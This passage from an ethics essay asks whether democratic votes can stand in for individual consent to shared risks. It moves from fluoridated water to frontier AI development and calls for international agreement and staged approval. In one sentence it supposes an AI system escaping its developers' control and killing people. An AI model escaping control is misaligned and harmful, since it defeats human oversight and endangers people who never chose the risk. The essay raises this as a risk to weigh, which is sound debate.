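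Decisions about water and public health have to be made collectively. Suppose a town is considering adding fluoride to its water to protect children's teeth. It can't send fluoride to one house and not the next. If every household had a veto, one objector could block the plan for the whole town, and if residents had no say, the water company would decide. Voting at least lets people argue about the plan and elect a different council if they change their minds.

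O'Neill isn't confident that voting can replace consent. Thomas reports that she worries democratic decisions may violate basic ethical norms, and that she thought Britain's media weren't good enough to support proper public discussion. The other protections still matter because a majority can make a decision that wrongs people. If it voted to send the dirtiest water to the poorest street, for example, it would wrong the people who live there even though the decision was collective.

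### A risk that nobody can decline alone

Most of the AI systems in earlier examples were like medical treatments. The patient could refuse the note-taker, and the man with the mole might find another clinic. The risks of developing frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, are more like fluoride in the water. People can't avoid these risks by refusing to use the systems, because a system that escapes its developers' control or helps somebody build a biological weapon could kill people who have never used a chatbot.

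Some people worried about this have asked for a collective decision. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass humans at most mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These two requirements match the two conditions in O'Neill's sentence quite closely. Scientists would understand the proposal on behalf of most people, who can't, and the public as a whole could refuse it even though no individual can.

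In July 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" again raised the question of how fast development should go. In September, President Donald Trump refused to slow it. He had won an election, so one could say the American public had made its decision through him.

There is a good case for letting democratic authorisation stand in for individual refusal. If everyone had a veto, there would be no roads, no vaccination programmes and no AI. Refusal can also cause harm. If an advanced system would have found a treatment for a child's cancer, a ban harms that child, who had no more say than anyone else. Somebody has to weigh these risks, and a government that voters can remove has a better claim to do it than a company that expects to profit. A government can also force companies to stop, whereas a customer who cancels her subscription has hardly any effect.

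But a vote for a president is a poor substitute for consent to a particular risk. People consent to something as it is described to them, so a consent form for tumour research does not cover a study of heavy drinking. People voted for Trump for many reasons, including prices and immigration, and few of them can have had in mind a specific system with a specific chance of going wrong.

Elections also work as a form of refusal largely because voters can choose again in a few years. Similarly, a town that dislikes fluoride in its water can stop adding it. An AI disaster might leave nobody able to change course, so a right to withdraw afterwards would be of very little use. This is a strong reason to ask for agreement before a dangerous step, and from more than a bare majority.

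Voters depend on others for their understanding too. Much of what they know about frontier systems comes from the companies that build them, and some will ask a chatbot about them. O'Neill's doubts about public discussion were about newspapers and broadcasters. A chatbot can also hold a persuasive private conversation with each user, which newspapers and broadcasters couldn't do.

The most awkward problem is that the people at risk don't all vote in the same place. A farmer in Kenya would be as exposed to an engineered pandemic as a programmer in California, but neither American voters nor their president can consent on his behalf. Children and people not yet born have no vote anywhere. A public that wants to refuse may also be unable to, because another country goes ahead. This is at least as good an argument for an agreement between countries as it is against slowing down, which is how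 supporters of rapid development often use it. An agreement is the only way most of the people at risk could have any say.

Democratic authorisation therefore seems able to replace individual refusal only in part. It works better when people vote on something definite. A parliament could approve one stage of development, with stated safeguards and outside checks, and require a new vote before the next. The public would then have some chance of understanding the proposal and a regular opportunity to say no. Approval wouldn't release the developer from its duties to people who can't refuse. If a company hid a bad test result, it would have deceived the voters as well, and their approval would count for about as much as the consent of a patient whose surgeon had lied to her.
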